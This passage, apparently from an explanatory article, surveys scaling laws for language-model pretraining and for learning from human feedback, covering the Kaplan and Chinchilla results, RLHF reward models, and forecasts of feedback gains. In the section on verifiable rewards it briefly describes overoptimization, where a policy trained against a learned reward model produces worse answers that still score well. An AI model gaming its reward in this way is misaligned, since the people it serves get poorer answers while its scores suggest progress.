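# Scaling laws for data, compute and human feedback, and whether gains from feedback are predictable

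## What a scaling law says and how models learn from feedback

In machine learning, a scaling law is a formula fitted to experiments that predicts how well a neural network will perform from the resources that went into it. These are usually the size of the network, the amount of training data and the number of arithmetic operations in training. The best-known scaling laws concern large language models, the networks behind chatbots. Scaling laws matter because nobody can tune the largest training runs by trial and error. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives this as the main reason the company built training methods that behave the same way at small and large scale.

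Chatbots also go through a later stage of training, in which they learn from judgments of their answers. Researchers began studying more recently whether the gains from this feedback follow formulas as dependable as those for earlier training, and the answer is less settled.

### Parameters, tokens, compute and loss

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network, and their count, N, is the usual measure of its size. Pretraining runs a large body of text, D tokens long, through the network and adjusts the parameters to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. A pretrained model that has not been trained on feedback is called a base model.

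Compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOPs) that training uses. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates it as C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 1 billion parameters that trains on 20 billion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10^20 operations. A machine doing 10^15 operations a second would take about a day and a half.

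Loss measures how badly the model predicts. Take the sentence "The cat sat down", treat each word as one token, and suppose the model gives the words these probabilities:

| Word | Probability given the words before it | Negative natural logarithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| cat | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| sat | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| down | 0.40 | 0.92 |

The loss is the average of the last column, 1.73. It is measured in nats because the logarithms are natural. Chang's *Scaling Laws for LLMs* gives the same formula along with its exponential, perplexity. The perplexity here is 5.6, which is equivalent to the uncertainty of a choice among 5.6 equally likely words. If more training raises the probability of "cat" to 0.10 and changes nothing else, the loss falls to 1.55. A network that assigned equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in Kaplan and colleagues' vocabulary would have a loss of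 10.8.

Researchers measure loss on held-out text, which the model never trained on, because a model can score well on its training text by memorizing it.

### The power law and its floor

Most scaling laws for loss have the form

L(x) = E + k·x^(−a)

where x is the resource (parameters, tokens or compute), and k, a and E are numbers that come out of the fit. The second term is a power law: multiplying x by a fixed factor always multiplies that term by another fixed factor. The exponent a sets how large the second factor is.

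If E is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives log L = log k − a·log x, a straight line with slope −a. The runs should therefore fall on a straight line when plotted on log-log axes, where each step along either axis is a multiplication. With a = 0.1, doubling the data multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.1), or 0.933, a cut of about 7%. Ten times the data multiplies it by 0.794, a cut of about 21%. These sizes are realistic. In one of Kaplan and colleagues' fits, doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95.

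When a scaling law's exponent, a, is small, lowering the loss takes a large increase in the resource. Zhao and Ren (2026) calculate in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* that halving the reducible part of the loss takes 2^(1/a) times as much of the resource, or 1,024 times as much at a = 0.1. The loss can therefore follow the law exactly and still fall very little when the resource is next doubled.

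E, the irreducible loss, is the loss that no amount of data or model size removes. Even a perfect reader couldn't fully predict text, because many words could follow "She opened the". In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) interpret E as the entropy of the data, which is the loss that a model with exactly the right probabilities would still have. They interpret the rest of the loss as a KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the logarithm of each outcome's probability under the first distribution divided by its probability under the second, averaged over outcomes drawn from the first. If the first distribution gives two answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the second gives them 0.5 each, the divergence is 0.8·log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2·log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19 nats.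 Identical distributions have a divergence of zero.

With a floor, the same exponent gives a smaller percentage reduction in total loss. If the loss is 3.0 and E is 1.5, the power law applies only to the 1.5 above the floor, so at a = 0.1 a tenfold increase in data cuts the total by 10%, compared with 21% without the floor. On log-log axes, the total loss curve flattens as it nears the floor, and only L − E stays straight.

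Estimating E is hard because it is the value the curve would reach far beyond the data. Henighan and colleagues found floors for images and video, but could not get a meaningful estimate for language even from the largest models of 2020. Leaving out the floor can make a forecast inaccurate. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) tests this on Pythia, a public family of language models, using a benchmark in which models predict the last word of a passage. The paper reports that a power law without a floor predicted a loss 0.50 nats too low for the 12-billion-parameter model. Adding one more fitted number to the formula cut the average error on the held-out models from 22% to 6%, and from 22% to 10% on a version of the family trained on deduplicated text.

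An exponent is also specific to the family of models and the range over which researchers measured it. An error in the exponent causes a larger forecast error the further the forecast extrapolates. If the true exponent is 0.09 and the fit gives 0.10, a forecast will be about 2% too low for ten times the compute and about 7% too low for a thousand times, even if everything else is right.

### Learning from human comparisons

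Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, which is different from giving answers that people want. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is meant to teach the model to give such answers, by training it to score well with a second model that has learned human preferences. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied RLHF to summaries of Reddit posts, and its procedure shows every component of the method.

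The researchers began with a language model they had already trained to imitate human-written summaries. People then chose the better of two summaries of the same post. The published dataset contains 64,832 such comparisons. The hired labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Preference labels are therefore partly unpredictable, much as text is.

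Next comes the reward model, a network trained on the comparisons to score answers. Stiennon and colleagues built it from the summarizing model by adding an output that produces a single number, r. For each comparison the training loss is

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The difference in scores therefore stands for the reward model's confidence that people would choose the first answer. Equal scores mean a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. If the chosen answer scores one point higher, the probability is 0.73 and the loss 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31. This is again a negative log probability, though of a human choice and not of a word, which is one reason to hope that it might obey a similar law. Only differences matter, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing.

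Finally, reinforcement learning trains the policy, the model that produces the answers. The policy writes a summary, the reward model scores the whole of it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring summaries become more likely. The quantity being maximized has a second term:

r − β·log(π/π_start)

Here π is the probability that the policy now gives to its answer, π_start is the probability that the starting model would have given it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If an answer has become 100 times more likely and β is 0.05, the penalty is 0.05 × ln 100, or about 0.23 points of reward. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the KL divergence between the trained policy and its starting point, which is why the penalty is called a KL penalty. Stiennon and colleagues say that it keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and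 keeps the answers similar to those the reward model saw in training.

People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times the size trained only by imitation. Developers often repeat the cycle with new comparisons. Meta's Llama 2 went through five rounds, according to Wolfe's *The Story of RLHF*.

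### Rewards that a program can check

Some answers can be graded without anyone's opinion. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, or running code against tests. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) had the policy write 16 answers to each problem, gave correct answers +1 and incorrect ones −1, and made answers that scored above the average for their problem more likely. They used neither a learned reward model nor a KL penalty.

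A reward model is an estimate of what people like, so a policy trained hard enough against it can end up giving worse answers that still score well. This failure is known as overoptimization. A checker for final answers leaves much less room for it, but is possible only for tasks where someone can specify what counts as correct, which excludes tasks like writing a letter of condolence.

In practice, the categories mix. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained a single reward model on both kinds of label, using a pairwise loss for preferences and a yes-or-no loss for correctness. About 60% of their data was mathematics and code. A result reported as RLHF may therefore depend a good deal on problems with definite answers, so it helps to check which kind of reward produced it.

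### Four meanings of "more feedback"

In pretraining, "more data" has a fairly plain meaning. "More feedback" can refer to any of four quantities, each with its own unit:

| Quantity | Unit | What an increase means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of comparisons | labeled pairs | people have judged more answers |
| Size of the reward model | parameters | a larger network learns from the judgments |
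| Distance from the starting policy | KL divergence, in nats | the policy's answers have changed more |
| Reinforcement learning compute | FLOPs or GPU-hours | the policy has written more answers and had more updates |

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) show how to separate the effects of reward model size, the number of comparisons and how far the policy has moved. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so a large reward model provided the labels instead. They varied the size of the trained reward models from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, with the number of comparisons fixed at 90,000. In other experiments they fixed the size at 12 million parameters and varied the number of comparisons. During each run they tracked how far the policy had moved from its starting point.

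Distance is the least intuitive of the four. It gave clean trends within one method, but Gao and colleagues advise against using it to compare methods. They studied reinforcement learning and best-of-n, which samples n answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers moves the output only about 6 nats from the starting policy, while reinforcement learning moved it much further for a similar improvement. A policy can also drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds distance without any benefit.

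Compute can grow without new labels. Khatri and colleagues scaled it by passing repeatedly over the same set of roughly 50,000 mathematics problems. They measured it in GPU-hours, the total time their processors ran, rather than in operations. In a typical run, 64 of their 80 processors only generated answers, and the other 16 updated the policy. A GPU-hour depends on the chip and includes time spent waiting, so better scheduling alone can make a curve rise faster. Such a curve therefore can't be compared directly with a pretraining curve that uses C ≈ 6ND.

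### Why a pass rate needs a different curve

Loss falls toward a floor. Feedback studies often report something else, the pass rate, which is the share of problems solved and cannot exceed 100%. Khatri and colleagues describe it with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the policy has made half of its total gain, and B sets the steepness. With R₀ = 0.20, A = 0.65 and B = 1, the pass rate is 42.5% at C_mid, 56% at four times that compute and 62% at sixteen times. The middle of this curve can look like a log-linear law, in which multiplying compute by a fixed factor always adds the same number of percentage points. A log-linear law cannot hold indefinitely, because the pass rate cannot exceed 100%.

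The predicted ceiling can depend heavily on which curve is fitted. Khatri and colleagues fitted two formulas to the same stretch of one long run, from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours. A power law with an adjustable ceiling predicted an eventual pass rate of 100%. A sigmoid predicted 64.5%, and the run leveled off near 65%. When they dropped the points before 5,000 GPU-hours, the power law's ceiling fell to 74% and the sigmoid's did not change. The two formulas become the same at high compute, so the power law gives the right ceiling only after most of the run is over, too late for a useful forecast.

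Another option is to transform the score. For a set of programming problems, OpenAI fitted a power law to the average of −log(pass rate), which has no upper limit and reaches zero when the model solves every problem. This assumes an eventual pass rate of 100%, which is reasonable for some tasks but a strong assumption for others.

### What counts as predictable

A smooth curve fitted to finished training runs is weak evidence for a scaling law, because a formula with three or four adjustable numbers will closely fit many sets of points. A correct forecast of a larger run's result, made before that run, is stronger evidence.

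Pretraining has met that standard several times. OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss shortly after the run began, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute and no partial results from the run. The company also registered predictions for programming problems before training finished, leaving out the 15 hardest. Those predictions were largely accurate, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. Marin's *About Delphi* describes a pre-registered forecast for a model with 25 billion parameters that came within 0.2% of the final loss, using a 300th of the compute. The method has also worked outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) reports that five particle-physics models, trained after the fit with up to 113 times its largest compute, all had losses within 1% of the prediction.

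Successes like these may get more attention than failures. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews the record and concludes that predicting large runs from small ones has proved difficult. It cites a survey that found published estimates hard to reproduce and estimates from small models unreliable.

Some forecasts about feedback have also been confirmed, but they are more limited. Gao and colleagues chose their formula for best-of-n using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it at n = 60,000, which they call a "true advance prediction". The judge in that experiment was another network rather than a person. Khatri and colleagues fitted their sigmoid to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and it matched the next 50,000. That test only doubled the length of a single run, while the Delphi forecast extended 300 times past its data to a model that did not yet exist.

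## 2017 to 2020: loss falls as a power of data, model size and compute

Before 2017, most theories of learning predicted that error falls as a power of the amount of training data, usually with an exponent of 0.5 or 1. With an exponent of 0.5, four times the data halves the error. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) measured the relationship on real tasks. They found power laws on almost all of them, but the exponents were between about 0.07 and 0.35, so real networks needed far more data to reduce error than the theories implied.

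### Learning curves in four fields

The team, at the technology company Baidu, took leading published networks for each task, shuffled the training set and cut it into subsets, each about twice the size of the one before. For each subset, they searched for the network size that gave the lowest error on held-out examples. Plotting this error against subset size gives a learning curve. The experiments used roughly 50 years of processor time.

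| Task | Quantity measured | Exponent | Reduction from doubling the data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German-to-English translation | share of tokens wrong | 0.128 | 8% |
| Predicting the next word | loss | 0.066 | 4% |
| Predicting the next character | loss | 0.094 | 6% |
| Image classification | share of first guesses wrong | 0.309 | 19% |
| Speech recognition | share of characters wrong | 0.299 | 19% |

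Language, which later attracted the largest training budgets, had the flattest curves. At these exponents, halving the image error takes about 9 times the data, while halving the word-prediction loss takes about 39,000 times, even if neither curve levels off first. The exponent also depends on the metric, and for images it rose from 0.309 to 0.488 when the researchers counted an image as correct if the right label was among the network's top five guesses.

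Hestness and colleagues divide a learning curve into three regions. In the first, networks have too little data to do better than guessing. On a dataset with 1,000 image categories, this region lasted until there were about 25 images per category. In the second, the power-law region, loss falls as a power of the amount of data. In the third, the curve flattens at a floor, which mislabeled examples can raise. The team saw this floor only in toy problems but expected it in real tasks too.

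A curve can also flatten early because the network is too small. One speech network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and another with 6 million stopped at around 860 hours. A plateau is therefore poor evidence that more data has stopped helping, unless someone has also tried a larger network.

The most useful finding for forecasting was that better designs lowered the curve without making it steeper. Two quite different word-prediction networks had nearly identical exponents. Changing the training algorithm lowered the character-level loss by about 5% and barely changed the slope. If this holds generally, developers can compare designs on small datasets, using little compute, and expect the better one to stay ahead on large datasets.

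On the largest subsets, though, results drifted above the line. The researchers took this as a sign of poor training settings, and further tuning closed much of the gap. That is a sensible way to debug a network, but it makes the law hard to refute, because a miss is blamed on the settings rather than the formula.

### One formula for data and model size

Hestness and colleagues had to search for the right network at every data size, including the largest, which is expensive for a method meant to save large runs. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, removed the search by fitting data and model size together:

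error(n, m) = a·n^(−α) + b·m^(−β) + c

Here n is the amount of training data, m is the number of parameters and c is the error that remains however large both become. The first term is the error from having too little data, and the second is the error from having too small a network. Adding parameters shrinks only the second term, so it helps little once the first term is much larger. The full version applies another function to this sum, which levels off at the error rate of random guessing when the data or the network is tiny.

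They fitted the formula to six image datasets and three text datasets, with 42 to 49 combinations of data and model size for each, and kept the training settings fixed as the networks grew. To test extrapolation on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, they fitted the formula to networks with at most a sixteenth of the full parameter count and an eighth of the images. The average error in its predictions for all the larger combinations was 4.5%, with a standard deviation of 4.7%. On a dataset of Wikipedia articles, the average error was 0.5% and the standard deviation 1.7%. Errors in opposite directions cancel in these averages, so the standard deviations are a better guide to how far to trust a single forecast.

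Extrapolation was inaccurate when the small runs did little better than random guessing, because the curve is nearly flat in that region. This happened with small datasets of aircraft photographs and textures.

The exponents from this formula also differ greatly from the earlier ones. For ImageNet, Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted a data exponent of 0.75, while Hestness and colleagues had 0.309 with the same kind of network. The 2019 fit subtracts a floor of about 20%, which makes the exponent larger and probably explains part of the difference. Because an exponent depends on the formula as well as the task, it means little when quoted without the formula.

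### Three laws for language models

Kaplan and colleagues applied this approach to the Transformer, the network design behind most large language models since. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and their training sets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion, all from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They did not count the parameters that store a representation of each vocabulary item and each position in the text, because including them made the trend less clear.

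Three separate laws came out, each for the case where only one resource is scarce:

| Scarce resource | Fitted law for the loss | Reduction from ten times as much |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters, N | (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076 | 16% |
| Training tokens, D | (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095 | 20% |
| Compute, C | (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050 | 11% |

Compute is measured in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 8.64 × 10^19 operations. The compute law applies when the developer picks the best model size for each compute budget. Its exponent is corrected for the number of tokens the model processes between updates, and was 0.057 without that correction.

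None of the three laws includes a floor on loss. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the lines must eventually flatten, but saw no sign of it in the range they tested. The data law had the narrowest support, with evidence covering little more than two orders of magnitude, compared with about six for parameters and eight for compute.

The shape of the network hardly mattered. With the same number of parameters, a network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. The type of network mattered more. An older recurrent design matched Transformers on the first tokens of a passage but fell behind on later ones. On text unlike the training data, such as books and Wikipedia, loss was somewhat higher than on text like the training data, but the two fell in parallel as the models grew.

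Like Rosenfeld and colleagues, they also fitted a joint formula:

L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D

The joint fit gave α_N = 0.076, α_D = 0.103, N_c = 6.4 × 10^13 and D_c = 1.8 × 10^13, slightly different from the separate fits. Take a model with 100 million parameters and 1 billion training tokens. The first term is 640,000^0.738, or about 19,200, and the second is 18,000. Their sum raised to the power 0.103 is 2.96. Repeating the calculation with more of each resource gives:

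| Parameters | Training tokens | Predicted loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 million | 1 billion | 2.96 |
| 1 billion | 1 billion | 2.79 |
| 100 million | 10 billion | 2.79 |
| 1 billion | 10 billion | 2.42 |

Increasing the parameters tenfold lowers the loss by 0.17 nats, and so does increasing the data tenfold. Increasing both tenfold lowers it by 0.54 nats, well over the 0.34 from adding the separate gains. With the data fixed at 1 billion tokens, even an infinitely large model would only reach a loss of 2.74 nats. Kaplan and colleagues' rule of thumb was that a model 8 times larger needs about 5 times the data to avoid a penalty.

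### The advice to build larger models

The joint formula describes models that train until their loss stops improving. A developer with a fixed amount of compute could instead train a larger model and stop before that point. To find the best model size for each amount of compute, Kaplan and colleagues fitted another formula, which predicts loss from model size and the number of updates. The best model size grew as C^0.73, where C is compute, and the data as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer should therefore train a model about 5 times larger on only about twice the data.

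In the training runs reported in "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020), larger models reached any given loss after seeing fewer tokens. The paper therefore recommends training a large model and stopping early, while its loss is still about 10% above where it would settle. It calculates that this takes 65% less compute than reaching the same loss by training a smaller model to within 2% of its final loss. The paper concludes that "big models may be more important than big data".

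"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" estimates that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss. Picking slightly the wrong size therefore adds little compute, but such a shallow minimum is also hard to locate, and small errors in locating it change the exponent of 0.73.

Earlier evidence had suggested that data should grow faster than model size. In Hestness and colleagues' word-prediction experiments, the best model size grew as roughly the 0.69 power of the data, so a model 10 times larger went with about 28 times the data. For the same increase in model size, Kaplan and colleagues' rule for avoiding a data penalty gives 5.5 times the data, and their rule for spending compute gives 2.3 times. These figures aren't fully comparable, because the 2017 team looked for the best model size for a given dataset without considering compute.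 Kaplan and colleagues noted the disagreement over data but didn't resolve it.

Kaplan and colleagues also found a contradiction in their own results. If data grows as slowly as they advised, the loss predicted from compute eventually drops below the lowest loss that the data law allows. The two predictions cross at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, with a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats, though the compute, parameter and token figures could each be wrong by a factor of ten. At least one of the laws has to fail by that point. They speculated that the crossing might mark where a model has learned everything predictable in text, but a wrong exponent would also produce a crossing.

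### Images, video and mathematics

The results above are all for text. Henighan and colleagues, a team that included many of the same researchers, trained Transformers to predict images, video, pairs of images and captions, and the answers to computer-generated mathematics problems. In each domain, loss followed a power law plus a floor. The exponents for compute were 0.17 for mathematics, 0.14 for video, and between 0.10 and 0.19 for images. The range for images came from changing only the resolution of the same photographs, with an exponent of 0.19 at 8 by 8 pixels and 0.10 at 32 by 32.

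Researchers could follow the power law nearly to its floor with the smallest images, but not with language. The floor for a whole 8-by-8 image was about 600 nats, and models with around a billion parameters came within a few nats of it. The part of the loss above the floor stayed on its power law even when it was very small.

Larger models can keep getting better at a related task even when their original loss is close to its floor. When the researchers retrained their 32-by-32 image models to name the object in a picture, the classification error kept falling as a power of model size, even among models whose original loss had almost flattened out. On mathematics problems harder than any in training, however, models of different sizes with the same training loss did about equally well, so a larger model helped only by reaching a lower loss.

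The best model size grew as a power of compute with an exponent between 0.64 and 0.75 in every domain. This gave only limited support to the advice from language models, because closely related teams produced all of the estimates with much the same training methods, and any bias in those methods could appear in every domain. Henighan and colleagues found the same contradiction between the compute and data laws in images, showed that changing the allocation exponent by 5% moved the point where the laws cross a long way, and warned that the best balance of model size and data might change at larger scale.

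### GPT-3 as a test

In May 2020, four months after Kaplan and colleagues published their formulas, OpenAI described GPT-3, a model more than 100 times the size of the largest one in their study. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained GPT-3 and seven smaller models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. They trained so many sizes partly to check the power law.

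The power law held for another two orders of magnitude of compute. Brown and colleagues saw "only a slight (if any) departure" from the line, and said elsewhere in the paper that the curve might be bending slightly. Henighan and colleagues list a compute exponent of 0.048 for the GPT-3 results, compared with the earlier 0.050. At the roughly 3,600 petaflop/s-days used for GPT-3, the January formula gives a loss of 1.76 and the line fitted to the new results gives 1.73. The difference of 0.03 is small compared with the improvement of 0.46 that the January formula predicts over the last hundredfold increase in compute.

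Some of that closeness is luck, since GPT-3 was trained on a different mix of text, in passages twice as long. But the prediction was still a real extrapolation, because it applied a published formula to models that had not been used to fit it. The trend also showed no obvious break, even within a factor of three of the compute at which Kaplan and colleagues expected their laws to conflict.

OpenAI provides the clearest record of a laboratory changing its plans because of these results. Henighan and colleagues say that scaling laws partly motivated GPT-3. In the two years before GPT-3, the largest Transformer language models had grown from 100 million parameters to 17 billion. Some researchers argued against continuing to add much more hardware and data, because doubling the model size had recently added only 1.5 percentage points on a benchmark in which models predict the last word of a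 passage. GPT-3 raised the best score on that benchmark from 68% to 76%, and to 86% when its prompt included worked examples.

The laws also shaped how OpenAI divided compute between model size and data. Brown and colleagues write that, based on Kaplan and colleagues' analysis, they trained much larger models on far fewer tokens than was usual. Their 2.7-billion-parameter model used about as much compute as RoBERTa-Large, an earlier model with 355 million parameters. GPT-3 had only 1.7 training tokens per parameter. For the same compute, the formula with Kaplan and colleagues' constants gives an even larger model, with roughly 300 to 500 billion parameters, and even less data. Later studies, starting with Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022, shifted the balance toward smaller models with more data, as the survey *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) recounts.

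## 2022 onward: how to divide compute between model size and data

GPT-3 and the larger models that followed it had too many parameters for the amount of text they trained on. The evidence came from DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, March 2022). DeepMind trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, to find how to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and data for the lowest loss. The paper concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, a developer should use about 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the tokens. For the same increase, Kaplan and colleagues had advised about 5 times the parameters and twice the tokens.

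### Three ways to find the best split

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split between model size and data in three ways. In one, they trained each model size four times, with the longest run 16 times as long as the shortest, and recorded the loss throughout. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they found the run with the lowest loss, then fitted a power law to the model sizes of those runs. The best model size grew as C^0.50, where C is compute.

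Another method compared models at equal compute. The researchers set nine budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 operations, and trained a range of model sizes at each, so larger models saw fewer tokens. For each budget, plotting final loss against model size gives a U-shaped curve, with models that are too small on one side and models with too little data on the other. They fitted a parabola to each curve to find its lowest point, and found that the best model size grew as C^0.49, where C is compute. The parabola is a weakness of this method because it is symmetric and the real curve may not be. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) traces systematic errors to this asymmetry and to testing model sizes that aren't centered on the lowest point.

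The remaining method fitted one formula to all the final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Rosenfeld and colleagues had used almost the same form in 2019. The A term is the loss added by limited model size, and the B term is the loss added by limited data. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which imply that the best model size grows with compute C as about C^0.46.

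### Deriving the split

Suppose a developer has C operations to spend. Since C ≈ 6ND, choosing N fixes D at C/(6N), and the loss depends on N alone:

L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C)^β

A larger model has a smaller A term and a larger B term, because the budget then covers fewer tokens. At the lowest loss, the derivative with respect to N is zero, which gives

α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β

At this point a 1% increase in parameters lowers the loss by as much as a 1% increase in data, so moving compute from one to the other gains nothing. Solving for N and D gives

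N = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, N and D both grow as the square root of compute, so the number of tokens per parameter stays constant. If β is smaller than α, as in the published fit, data should grow somewhat faster than model size. The best split therefore depends on the ratio of two small fitted exponents, and errors in them that barely affect the predicted loss can change the split substantially.

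### Gopher and Chinchilla

DeepMind's largest language model at the time was Gopher, with 280 billion parameters. The three methods put the best size for Gopher's compute between 40 and 70 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and more than four times Gopher's data. The published constants give these predictions:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
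| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.1 | 20 |
| Irreducible loss, E | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| Loss from limited size, A/N^α | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Loss from limited data, B/D^β | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Most of Gopher's avoidable loss comes from its limited data. Training it on 1% more tokens would lower the loss about four times as much as adding 1% more parameters. Shrinking the model to Chinchilla's size, a quarter of Gopher's, raises the predicted loss by 0.03 nats, while Chinchilla's extra data lowers it by 0.09. Hoffmann and colleagues describe the two models as using the same compute. Chinchilla used 17% more by the 6ND estimate, but 17% more tokens would lower Gopher's predicted loss by only about 0.01 nats.

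Chinchilla did much better than Gopher on benchmarks, even though the gain was only 0.06 nats. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. On 62 of the varied tasks in BIG-bench, it averaged 65.1%, compared with 54.4%. Chinchilla also takes about a quarter as much compute to run.

The split between size and data probably doesn't account for all of this. Chinchilla also used a newer optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, and stored a more precise copy of the parameters. These two changes alone lowered the loss in a test on a model with 680 million parameters. A smaller experiment tested the split more cleanly. For 10^21 operations, Kaplan and colleagues' formula gives an optimal size of about 4.7 billion parameters, and DeepMind's gives about 2.9 billion. DeepMind trained a model close to each size, with the same proportions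 and settings, and the smaller one ended with the lower loss.

### Why Kaplan and colleagues reached another answer

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the gap to the learning rate schedule, but two studies in 2024 found that the schedule accounts for little of it. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters, and developers usually lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every model, so the loss partway through a run was higher than it would have been if the run had been planned to stop there. This makes short training look worse than it is.

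One larger cause is that Kaplan and colleagues left embedding parameters, which represent vocabulary items and positions, out of their count of model size. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) used published information to work out the effect of this omission. They found that a model with N non-embedding parameters has roughly 47,491·N^(1/3) embedding parameters. By that formula, embeddings make up about 5% of a model with 1 billion non-embedding parameters, half of one with 10 million and over 80% of one with 1 million.

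In the smallest models, total size grows only as the cube root of the parameters that Kaplan and colleagues counted. The A term therefore falls with an exponent of α/3 instead of α, and the best size grows as C^(β/(α/3+β)). With constants from a later refit of DeepMind's data, that exponent is 0.76, compared with 0.51 when all parameters are counted. Pearce and Song generated artificial training curves from DeepMind's formula, covering the range of sizes in the 2020 study, and left embeddings out of the parameter count. The fitted exponent was 0.74 or 0.78, depending on the constants, close to Kaplan and colleagues' 0.73. They confirmed the effect on five real models with fewer than 5 million parameters, where the exponent was 0.49 with embeddings and 0.74 without.

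Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, took the experimental route. They approximated the 2020 setup with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, then corrected one thing at a time:

| Setup | Exponent for best model size |
| --- | --- |
| Kaplan and colleagues' setup | 0.84 |
| Also counting the output layer's compute | 0.71 |
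| Also shortening the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Also matching learning rate decay to run length | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimizer for each model size, with no decay | 0.50 |

The starting value is above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues' raw exponent was 0.88. They lowered it to 0.73 by correcting for batch size, the number of tokens processed between updates.

The output layer turns the network's internal state into probabilities for the next token. Leaving it out of the compute count understated the total by about 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest. Warm-up is the start of training, when the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues used a warm-up of 3,000 updates for every model, about 1.6 billion tokens, which was longer than some small models should have trained in total. Those models needed extra data to get through the warm-up, so the best amount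 of data appeared to grow slowly as compute increased. Their fixed batch size also left small models with only a few hundred updates. The experiment in the last row of the table used a constant learning rate and still gave DeepMind's exponent, which is strong evidence against the original explanation.

The two studies disagree about how much of the gap comes from counting, partly because Pearce and Song explain the corrected exponent of 0.73 while Porian and colleagues start from the raw one. They agree that the errors were worst in small models, which tilted the fitted line. After making all their corrections, Porian and colleagues extrapolated from budgets of at most 2.6 × 10^19 operations to Chinchilla's budget, more than 20,000 times larger, and predicted a model size within 15% of Chinchilla's. They knew the target beforehand, so this is weaker evidence than a forecast, but it suggests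 that small experiments can give the right split between model size and data if researchers tune every model size properly.

### Errors in DeepMind's constants

DeepMind's analysis had a problem too. The fitted formula implies far more data per parameter than the other two methods, and far more than Chinchilla received. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, investigated this at the research group Epoch AI. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered it from a chart in the paper, reading model size and compute from the position of each dot and loss from its color. This gave 245 runs, with losses accurate to about 0.01. They dropped five outliers that had very little data for their size and fitted the same formula to the rest:

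L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

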